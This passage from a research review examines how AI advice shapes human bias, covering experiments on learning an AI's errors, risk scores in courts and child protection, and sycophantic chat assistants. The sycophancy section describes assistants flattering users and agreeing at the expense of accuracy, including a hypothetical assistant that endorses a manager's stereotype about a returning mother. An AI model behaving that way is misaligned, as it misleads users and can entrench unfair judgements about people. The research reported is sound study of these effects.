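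Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have been slow to resume careful checking once the AI was gone, or they may have learned the AI's error. The results favour the second explanation. Samples with 60% dark cells were as close to the borderline as the samples the AI had mislabelled, but the AI had labelled the 60% samples correctly, and people who had used it misjudged only 1–2% of them afterwards. If people had just been checking less carefully, they would have made errors on both kinds of sample.

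Participants seem to have learned a lower threshold for calling a sample positive. If 40% dark cells is enough, so is 50%. The unaided rounds included samples that were half dark and half light, for which the instructions gave no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its error, while people who hadn't used it classified 43% that way. Among the medical students, the figures were 76% and 39%.

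Learning from the labels was somewhat reasonable, because the medical students had read that the system was developed to help doctors detect the disease, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. A beginner in that position may take consistent labels as a correction to the rule. Feedback might have weakened the false rule, though Vinas's doctors struggled to learn from the feedback they received. Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* tests this with the same task.

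These experiments are weaker evidence about prejudice than the word "bias" suggests. The unaided round came soon after the advice, so nobody knows whether the error would have lasted until the next day. The experiments also used dark and light cells rather than social groups. A recruiter who began to reject more women might notice and object, while nobody would object to a bias about the colour of a cell. However, the medical students could check every sample against a simple rule, and a recruiter has no such rule for judging who will do a job well.

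### Learning from a machine and from other people

People also pick up biases from each other. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people pick up more bias from machines. They first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants showed a small bias, answering "sad" 53% of the time.

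The researchers then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it enlarged the error, answering "sad" 65% of the time. When people's answers are noisy, a model trained to match them gains more by guessing the more common answer than by following the evidence. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". With nothing else to learn, it answered "sad" every time. When trained on correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

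Next, new participants judged 300 groups of faces. They gave their own answer, saw the adviser's, and could then change their mind. Some saw the classifier's answers. Others saw answers from people who had studied the first group's responses and who answered "sad" 55% of the time. The researchers also presented the classifier's answers as a person's, and people's answers as an AI's. Each arrangement had 50 participants.

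Glickman and Sharot measured learning from the answers participants gave before seeing the advice on each group of faces. The last column shows how much the share of "sad" answers rose from its level before any advice.

| Source of the advice | Label | Changed their answer when the adviser disagreed | Rise in "sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
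| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Human | 11% | 0.9 points |

Participants learned the most bias from an AI they knew was an AI, and no significant bias from people they knew were people. The source contributed because the classifier's answers were more biased than people's. The label also contributed, since participants were two to three times as willing to change their minds when they believed an AI, rather than a person, disagreed with them. Like the people in Logg's experiments, they were prejudiced in favor of the machine, and here that made them more biased.

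The comparison doesn't show that people learn more from a machine than from an equally biased person, because the classifier answered "sad" about 10 points more often than the human advisers. The classifier was also a single, consistent source, while the human answers came from 50 people. A single colleague with a strong, steady bias might have had more influence than those 50 people did.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they tested only one pass, from people to a machine and back to people. To complete the loop, they would have had to train another classifier on the answers of the newly biased participants. That classifier would probably have been even more biased, but they did not test this.

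### Who looks like a financial manager?

Glickman and Sharot then studied race and gender. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up about 44% of financial managers.

In the experiment that followed, 100 people repeatedly saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time at first, about twice the rate expected by chance, and 38% of the time after looking at a series of the generated images. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

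Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a machine can increase social prejudice in judgements people make without its help. Participants already held a stereotype, and it was stronger after they stopped seeing the AI's images. But the change was about six points, and the researchers measured it immediately. Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed on how long such effects last.

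Participants saw the images but received no recommendation and made no joint decision with the machine, so the result is more about exposure to biased output than about deciding with an AI adviser. They were also asked who was likely to hold a job, not who should get it. Someone may expect most financial managers to be white men and still interview applicants fairly, although such expectations can easily influence a quick decision.

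Studies have shown that people follow racially biased advice while they can see it, and that they can learn a machine's errors about cells and faces. But none of the hiring experiments tested people again after the biased advice had stopped, so researchers have yet to show that a recruiter who has used biased software goes on to discriminate without it.

### Accurate, balanced and reversed advice

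The same willingness to learn can make people better judges. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving to the right. They gave each estimate before seeing an algorithm's. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Both effects were larger in longer versions of the experiment, with 50 people each.

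The accurate and biased algorithms had about the same influence relative to the natural variation in people's answers, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. People have little reason to guard against bad advice when they underestimate its effect.

The medical students also benefited from accurate advice. After the AI was removed, those who had used it made almost no errors on the kinds of sample it had labelled correctly, while the other students misjudged about 2% of them. The gain was tiny because the task was already easy. It is also uncertain, since the statistical test treated each student's many answers as independent.

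Balanced advice can reduce a person's bias by diluting it. If a recruiter who favours men by 10 points lets an unbiased program decide half the cases, the decisions overall will favour men by 5 points. This may be why people with random advice in Peng's experiment favoured female teachers by 3 points, compared with 10 for people working alone. Random advice is a poor remedy, though, because it didn't make anyone more accurate.

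Advice skewed against the stereotype shifted decisions further than balanced advice did, replacing one bias with another. When the AI in Wilson's study recommended only Black, Asian or Hispanic men for well-paid jobs, participants gave those men most of the interviews 91% of the time, although the white applicants were equally qualified.

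## Do people apply machine advice differently to different groups?

The recruiters in Wilson's experiment passed on a bias that the researchers had built into the advice. Fair advice can also lead to unequal decisions if people follow it for some groups and override it for others. The John Deutsch Institute's *On Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), which presents a policy paper by the economist Tanvir Ahmed Khan, argues that outcomes also depend on how people interpret an algorithm's score, so whether the algorithm is fair is the wrong question for policymakers to ask.

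### Equal error rates and unequal decisions

Suppose a program labels 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B as high or low risk before trial. In each group, 30 people would miss court or be rearrested if released. The program labels 20 of those 30 and 20 of the other 70 as high risk, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

A judge releases everyone with a low-risk label. For people with a high-risk label, the judge follows the program 90% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. If the judge's overrides are unrelated to how people would really behave, the results are as follows.

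| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 40 | 40 |
| Detained | 36 | 24 |
| Detained needlessly | 18 of 70 (26%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |
| Released, then missed court or rearrested | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

Someone who audited only the program would find nothing wrong with it.

The program may still have made this judge fairer. If the judge used to detain 40 people from group A and 20 from group B, the program cut the gap from 20 people to 12. To show that advice makes decisions more unequal, a study therefore has to compare them with decisions made without the advice. Showing that people follow the advice unequally is not enough. Unequal overrides can also be justified if the judge has relevant information that the program lacks.

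In theory, accurate and unbiased advice can make a prejudiced person's decisions more unequal, as *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) describes. Suppose an employer hires anyone who seems to deserve at least 60 points, but takes 5 points off applicants from a group they dislike. Without AI, the employer misjudges everyone by 10 points, too high half the time and too low the other half. An applicant who deserves 62 then gets the job half the time in either group, because the 10-point error is larger than the 5-point penalty. If an AI reports exactly 62, the employer always hires the favoured applicant and always rejects the disliked one, whose score drops to 57.

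Precise advice reduces discrimination among stronger applicants. Without it, an employer always hires someone who deserves 72 from a group they favour, but rejects an equally strong applicant from a group they dislike whenever they underestimate that applicant. With precise advice, the employer hires both. Whether the AI increases discrimination overall therefore depends on how many applicants are close to the threshold.

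### Race and risk scores in an online experiment

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be rearrested before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real American defendants, which gave their race, gender, age, alleged offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew whether each had missed court or been rearrested. They paid participants more for accurate estimates.

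A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw a risk score. The model behind it used everything in the profile except race and gender, and it was about as accurate as the tools that American courts use. Green and Chen measured its influence by comparing the two groups' estimates for the same defendant:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

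The influence of the machine's score on people's estimates, measured in a way similar to weight of advice, averaged 0.61. The score had nearly the same influence for Black and white defendants when it was lower than people's own estimates, but when it was higher, people followed it more closely for Black defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a score higher than people's own estimates | 0.68 | 0.54 |
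| Average rise in estimated risk after such a score | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Participants' estimates above the score | 30% | 22% |
| Participants' estimates below the score | 29% | 37% |

The difference in influence amounts to about one percentage point of estimated risk, although it looks large. It was not statistically significant when Green and Chen averaged the estimates for each defendant (p = 0.076). It was significant only when they treated every estimate as a separate observation, even though each participant made 25 estimates.

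The last two rows of the table may reflect differences in defendants' records rather than a response to race itself. After Green and Chen controlled for each defendant's age, offence and record, race had no significant relation to whether people went above or below the score. Participants added extra risk for people with long records, which the score had already counted. Like Agarwal's radiologists, they were using the same evidence twice, and this affected Black defendants more because their records in the data were longer on average. Race did remain significant in a separate analysis of how far people followed higher scores.

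Even so, seeing the score reduced false alarms for defendants of both races. Green and Chen counted a false alarm whenever a participant put the risk at 50% or more for a defendant who went on to cause no trouble. The false alarm rate was 17.7% without the score and 14.8% with it, and would have been 10.1% using the score alone. For both races, participants achieved about 39% of the reduction they would have achieved by following the score completely. A large gap remained, with a rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants, but the rate was also higher for Black defendants when participants didn't see the score and when the score was used alone.

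Participants were poor judges of when to depart from the score. Those who were more confident in their estimates did worse. Participants' opinions of the score's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how accurate or fair it was on the cases they saw. Of the 156 people who described their strategy, the 10 who copied the score did best.

### Teachers with minority backgrounds

Green and Chen's participants might have treated a human expert's estimate in the same way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no automation bias. However,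 people may have relied too much on both.

The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions, so it is evidence of selective adherence to advice in general.

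They then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Shortly before, a scandal had broken out over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because there was no comparison group of civil servants who hadn't heard of the scandal. The earlier result may instead be less robust than it seemed.

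### Michael and Mehmet

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) looked for selective adherence in hiring. They asked 260 people, most of them in Germany, to review eight applicants for a management job and eight for a software job. A simulated algorithm had given each applicant a score out of 100, which participants could change with a slider. Most participants had no experience in human resources.

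Each applicant had an equally qualified counterpart. For half the participants, both applicants in a pair had nearly the same score. For the other half, applicants with Turkish names and photographs scored about 10 points lower than their German counterparts. The researchers expected people who disliked Turkish immigrants to leave this penalty in place.

On average, participants partly corrected the bias. They changed the biased scores more than the fair ones, mostly by raising the score of one of the Turkish applicants and lowering the scores of some of the Germans. Judging by the average corrections, they removed about 4 of the 10 points. They were also less satisfied with the final shortlist when it left out the Turkish applicants.

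The evidence on selective adherence itself is much weaker. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach correlated three measures of people's attitudes with the size of their corrections for each job. Only one of the six correlations was significant, and it was small (0.16 in size). They interpret it as evidence that people with warmer feelings towards Turks relied less on the algorithm. With six tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

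The measure also didn't distinguish between upward and downward corrections. A participant who lowered the Turkish applicants' scores even further would have counted as relying less on a biased algorithm. And the test included the 130 people who were given fair scores, so they had no biased advice to follow or reject. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether prejudiced people accept biased scores more readily.

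When the researchers asked directly, 54 of the 130 people who had seen biased scores said that the algorithm favoured Germans, as did 15 of the 130 who had seen fair scores. People with more negative feelings towards Turks were less likely to report a bias, but this analysis also mixed the two groups. The researchers' statistical model classified 73.5% of participants correctly, the same percentage they would have got by predicting that nobody would report a bias.

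People who made larger corrections were no more likely to report the bias. Some may have corrected individual scores without noticing the pattern, which would help those applicants but not warn the employer about the software.

### Does fair advice give prejudice more room?

Khan's theory predicts that a prejudiced person may discriminate more effectively with a fair adviser. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

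About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from one that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had. Before making any choices, everyone stated which types of applicant they preferred.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either one closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's suggestions.

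People who said they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them. This relation was equally strong without AI, with the fair AI and with the discriminatory AI, so the fair AI did not give people's prejudices more influence. The fair AI also removed the small advantage women had when professionals decided alone, but not the preference for certain nationalities.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the discriminatory one more often when it agreed with them. Both statements can be true of someone who gives the advice the same weight for every applicant and then adds their own preferences. In the cases with AI, this would look like selective adherence, even though the person would have been just as biased alone. The researchers could distinguish selective adherence from existing bias because they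 also had a group without AI.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges may use the same risk assessment differently for poorer and better-off defendants. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 American judges a written case to sentence, varying whether the defendant was poorer or better off and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The assessment made judges more likely to imprison the poorer defendant and less likely to imprison the better-off one. Because the case was otherwise the same, this is some of the clearest evidence that professionals can apply the same advice unequally. However, the judges knew the case was hypothetical.

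Records from real courts are harder to interpret. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. The assessment recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. According to Green and Chen, the share judges released on those terms rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back towards its old level. The analysis they cite found no effect on racial disparities.

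Albright (2019) found that the racial gap grew in Kentucky. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports Albright's two explanations: judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Differences between counties can widen the racial gap in release rates even if every judge treats both races alike. For example, one county might have 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and another 20 white and 80 Black. Both release 30% of each race. After judges get the tool, those in the mostly white county release 50% of each race, while those in the other county still release 30%. Across the two counties, the release rate is now 46% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants. Such differences may help explain why analyses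 that compare people across the state and analyses that compare them within each county can disagree about whether the tool affects disparities.

The difference in overrides is closer to selective adherence, but it has other possible causes. A judge sees things that the score leaves out, and those may differ on average between Black and white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac faced the same difficulty in studying Virginia, which introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to divert low-risk people from prison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, reports that the Virginia judges often departed from the recommendations. They were more lenient than recommended towards some defendants, depending on age, marital status and employment, and gave Black defendants longer sentences.

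Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against another racial group may explain the longer sentences. If so, the tool may have left judges' existing bias in place rather than made it worse. The evidence also doesn't suggest that Virginia's judges became dependent on the tool, because its effect on their decisions shrank over time.

### A randomised trial in court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk assessment. The assessment used the defendant's age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender, and recommended either cash bail or release on a promise to return to court. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the results in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

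Researchers can't count the judge's mistakes directly because nobody can observe how a defendant would have behaved without the bail the judge imposed. But the judge received assessments only in randomly chosen cases, so the cases with and without assessments had about the same mix of defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore estimate how much the assessment changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself.

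The assessment made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge went against its recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. When they disagreed, the assessment was usually harsher than the judge. Following it automatically would have produced more errors, especially by imposing cash bail on people who would not have committed a crime.

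Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the risk assessment had no effect on errors, whatever the defendant's race or gender. This counts against the fear that risk scores greatly increase racial bias in court. The trial can't rule out small effects, because it covered 1,891 cases and the assessment changed few decisions. If judges had responded as Green and Chen's participants did, with an extra percentage point of estimated risk for Black defendants, the trial could easily have missed it.

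Other field research gives little sign of a large effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues, who examined 21 articles and found little evidence that risk assessments changed racial or ethnic disparities. But Lawson and colleagues said that few of the studies were of high quality.

### A faulty score on a child protection hotline

Workers on the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a program has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. The highest-risk cases carry a "mandatory" label, but workers can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

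A technical fault temporarily fed some wrong information into the program. Deliberately showing workers false scores about real children would be unethical, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to see how professionals respond to such errors. They recalculated the correct scores and compared both versions with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the program was introduced.

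Workers often made the right decision despite a wrong score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened or offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases that reached them, compared with 15% of the rest. The workers therefore avoided many omission errors and seem to have picked the families who needed help.

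Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. When the program wrongly labelled a case mandatory, they still chose to investigate 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases with the label. Some of these investigations may be commission errors, but workers would have investigated some of the families even without seeing a score, and rejecting the label required a supervisor's approval.

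De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers could identify mistaken scores. But workers who ignored the score and judged each family on the facts would have produced much the same pattern. Workers did investigate more of the cases that deserved a mandatory label once they had the program, 71% compared with 58% before. But with the program, they investigated such cases about equally often whether the displayed score was high or much too low, which makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to the score.

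The program did not noticeably widen disparities. After its introduction, the share of reports that workers sent for investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that qualified for a mandatory label, the share rose for both groups, a little more for white children. The program's effect also did not depend on how poor the family's neighbourhood was, unlike what Skeem and colleagues found with judges. However, neighbourhood is only a rough guide to a family's income, and because the researchers compared periods before and after the program began, other changes could have affected the figures.

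Cheng and colleagues later compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm automatically. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. By overriding some of its advice, the workers reduced the gap to 9 points. Because the study compared the workers with the algorithm deciding alone, it doesn't show whether workers with the program were fairer than workers without it.

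### Why the field differs from the laboratory

People in online experiments have little to go on besides the advice. Green and Chen's participants saw the same five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender. They had almost no legitimate reason to depart from the score, so when they did, they were usually counting a fact twice or reacting to something deliberately left out of the model. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the program misread them.

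All the workers had also learned to screen calls before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would cope as well with a faulty score. The program showed the score without explaining it. Listing the facts behind the score might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records themselves.

Professionals may also have to answer for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that accountability reduced automation bias, and suggest that this matters for judges, whose work is highly visible and who sometimes face election. But being accountable to an employer doesn't necessarily make people fairer. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, who said they represented their company and would put its interests before their own view of fairness.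 They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

Many officials have to consider more than risk. A judge passing sentence thinks about what a crime deserves, and a hotline supervisor about how many investigators are available. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that a score may make officials pay more attention to risk and less to other goals. If so, more accurate predictions might not lead to better decisions. An experiment in which participants only make predictions can't detect this shift in attention.

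The discretion and extra information that let professionals correct a machine also make prejudice harder to detect. A judge who overrides a low-risk score for a Black defendant may know something alarming about the case or may be relying on a stereotype, and court records often don't show which. Angelova and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, tried to separate good overrides from bad ones by collecting more details from the case files of 62 judges. Some judges did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Others did worse, partly because they tended to jail defendants with an address in another state, which was a poor predictor of whether someone would misbehave before trial.

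## Do chat assistants that agree with their users strengthen prejudice?

A risk tool shows every judge who opens a case the same score, whatever they already think of the defendant. A chat assistant built on a language model gives different users different advice, because its reply depends on what each user asks, how they word it and what they revealed earlier in the conversation. Users can also keep asking, so they may read agreement repeatedly instead of seeing a single score.

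Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, extend the term to replies that approve of the user rather than of a claim. For example, if someone confesses to doing something wrong and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts what they said but still flatters them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy arises partly in training, because developers use people's ratings to shape the replies.

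### A manager's question

Suppose a manager must choose Anna or Tom to lead a project, and Anna has just returned from maternity leave. The manager tells a chat assistant that new mothers usually lose interest in demanding work and asks whether it makes sense to pick Tom. An agreeable assistant calls this a thoughtful concern and lists reasons for it, such as broken sleep, childcare and a wish for regular hours. The manager then asks how to tell Anna, and the assistant drafts a kind message, even though nobody has looked at Anna's work or asked whether she wants the project.

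The assistant produced the three reasons because the manager's question prompted them, but to the manager they seem to come from a neutral source. If the manager had suggested that returning mothers are especially keen to prove themselves, the assistant might have found three reasons for that too.

Suppose the manager is 60% sure of the claim and treats the assistant like a well-informed colleague, who would agree 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Agreement from such a colleague multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20, or 4, which raises the manager's confidence from 60% to 86%. A second agreeing reply raises it to 96%. But if the assistant would agree 90% of the time whether or not the claim were true, the correct multiplier is 90 ÷ 90, or 1, and the manager should still be 60% sure.

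Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that even a perfectly rational person becomes surer of a false idea if they take examples chosen to fit it as a fair sample. This manager counts their own opinion twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did with the same X-ray.

The exchange could give the manager a more extreme opinion, greater confidence in the same opinion, or a lower regard for mothers as a group. Only the last is social prejudice. A person can be completely confident in an extreme view on gun control without judging anybody by a stereotype.

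### Confidence without evidence

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with a number game. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule, but didn't tell them that the rule was "all three numbers are even". Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, said how sure they were, and got another sequence from an assistant based on GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, but 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong.

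| How the assistant chose its sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, while praising the person | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary assistant raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic ones did, although hardly anyone using it found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise, since people did no worse with the assistant that praised them. However, the difference between examples that fitted people's guesses and examples that contradicted them was not statistically significant. People who used either the ordinary assistant or the one that fitted its examples to their guesses clearly did far worse than those who saw random examples.

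### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues studied conflicts between people. In two experiments, participants imagined a quarrel in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an assistant over eight turns. The table compares the sycophantic replies with the others on seven-point scales.

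| Experiment | People | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's label | 801 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.03 | 0.49 |

In the experiment with labels, some participants read that a person had written the reply, and others read that an AI had. The label made no significant difference to either outcome, so the effect isn't automation bias, and a friend's flattery might do just as much harm.

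The experiments with imagined quarrels compared flattering replies with replies that told people they were wrong, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one.

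Sycophantic assistants do seem to leave the other person out. In an earlier version of their article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view significantly less often. The manager's assistant likewise never suggested asking Anna.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to validate one group's views on gun control and challenge a second group's, and gave it no instructions for a third. A fourth group chatted with it about cats and dogs.

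In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that an agreeable assistant made users' opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A challenging assistant made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, and GPT-4o without instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme.

Hedrih (2026) describes the last experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. It involved 1,183 people and tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Agreeable assistants made opinions more extreme than challenging assistants did, but only when both supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. In the manager's case, the list of reasons would therefore probably do more harm than the praise.

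Participants saw the agreeable assistants as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This mistake can lead people to treat an assistant's agreement as independent evidence. One of the other topics was immigration, but a stricter opinion on immigration policy doesn't show that someone has come to think worse of immigrants.

### Three weeks of agreement

Small effects might build up with use. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

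People with the agreeable assistant were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Their certainty did not grow over the three weeks, and they were no less willing to admit the limits of their knowledge. The assistant kept no information from earlier conversations, so the trial can't show what happens when an assistant builds up information about its user.

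The clearer changes were in how participants related to other people. Participants with the agreeable assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Someone who takes fewer questions to friends has fewer chances to hear that a stereotype is unfair. But participants did not spend less time with others, and the trial did not measure stereotypes.

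*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 95,405 messages from this trial to count how often people treated the assistant as an authority on a personal question, for example by asking it to decide for them instead of helping them think. Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. Since challenge had about the same effect as agreement, people may ask for more verdicts from an assistant that takes a firm position. The differences did not grow with time.

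### One-sided questions

Even a balanced assistant may receive biased questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary web search, some used a chat system that linked to its sources, and some used a chat system without links. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

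The researchers calculated the share of queries that leaned towards a person's existing view minus the share that leaned against it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for web search and 15–16 points for chat. People made about three and a half queries each, so chat led to roughly one more one-sided query for every two people. Adding links to sources in the chat did not reduce the difference.

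When they later read two new articles, chat users favoured the one that matched their view by 1.8–1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for web users. The size of that gap is uncertain because each group had only about 38 people. Chat did not change people's stated attitudes or make their essays more one-sided. In a second experiment, with 213 people, an assistant slanted towards users' opinions made their queries even more one-sided. The manager's question about new mothers is a one-sided query, and a slanted answer would encourage more of them.

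### When conversation weakens a belief

An assistant can also argue against its user. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had one try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) report in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* that belief fell by 19.4% after three rounds, compared with 2.9% in a control group, and that the effect was just as strong two months later. But Costello's team had designed the assistant to persuade, and a user looking for approval would not choose it.

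Ordinary sycophantic assistants can moderate people's choices too. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chose either after talking to an assistant or without one. The assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

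Even so, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the conversations would move these people further apart. The effect was weaker with a version of the assistant made deliberately more sycophantic, but its users still ended up no further apart than people who had no conversation.

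The replies apparently contained enough useful information to outweigh their slant. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect flattery and discount it. A manager who knows the assistant nearly always agrees can ignore its agreement. Consistent with this, frequent AI users moderated their choices more than occasional users did.

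An assistant that moderates people's views on investments won't necessarily moderate their stereotypes. An assistant can improve a forecast by supplying a relevant fact, but the manager's assistant has no facts about Anna. And if an assistant gave every manager the same stereotype, their decisions would converge but become more prejudiced.

### Attitudes to social groups

None of the experiments that compared agreeable assistants with neutral or challenging ones measured prejudice against a social group, so the effect of agreement on prejudice remains untested. The experiments do show that agreement can make people surer of themselves and, in some conditions, make their opinions more extreme.

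Jeboda and colleagues came closer to answering this question by studying how 658 white Americans saw immigrants from Latin America. Each participant had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which the researchers told to present immigrants as fellow Americans, as both American and Latin American, or as a separate group whose culture might be incompatible. A control group discussed technology instead.

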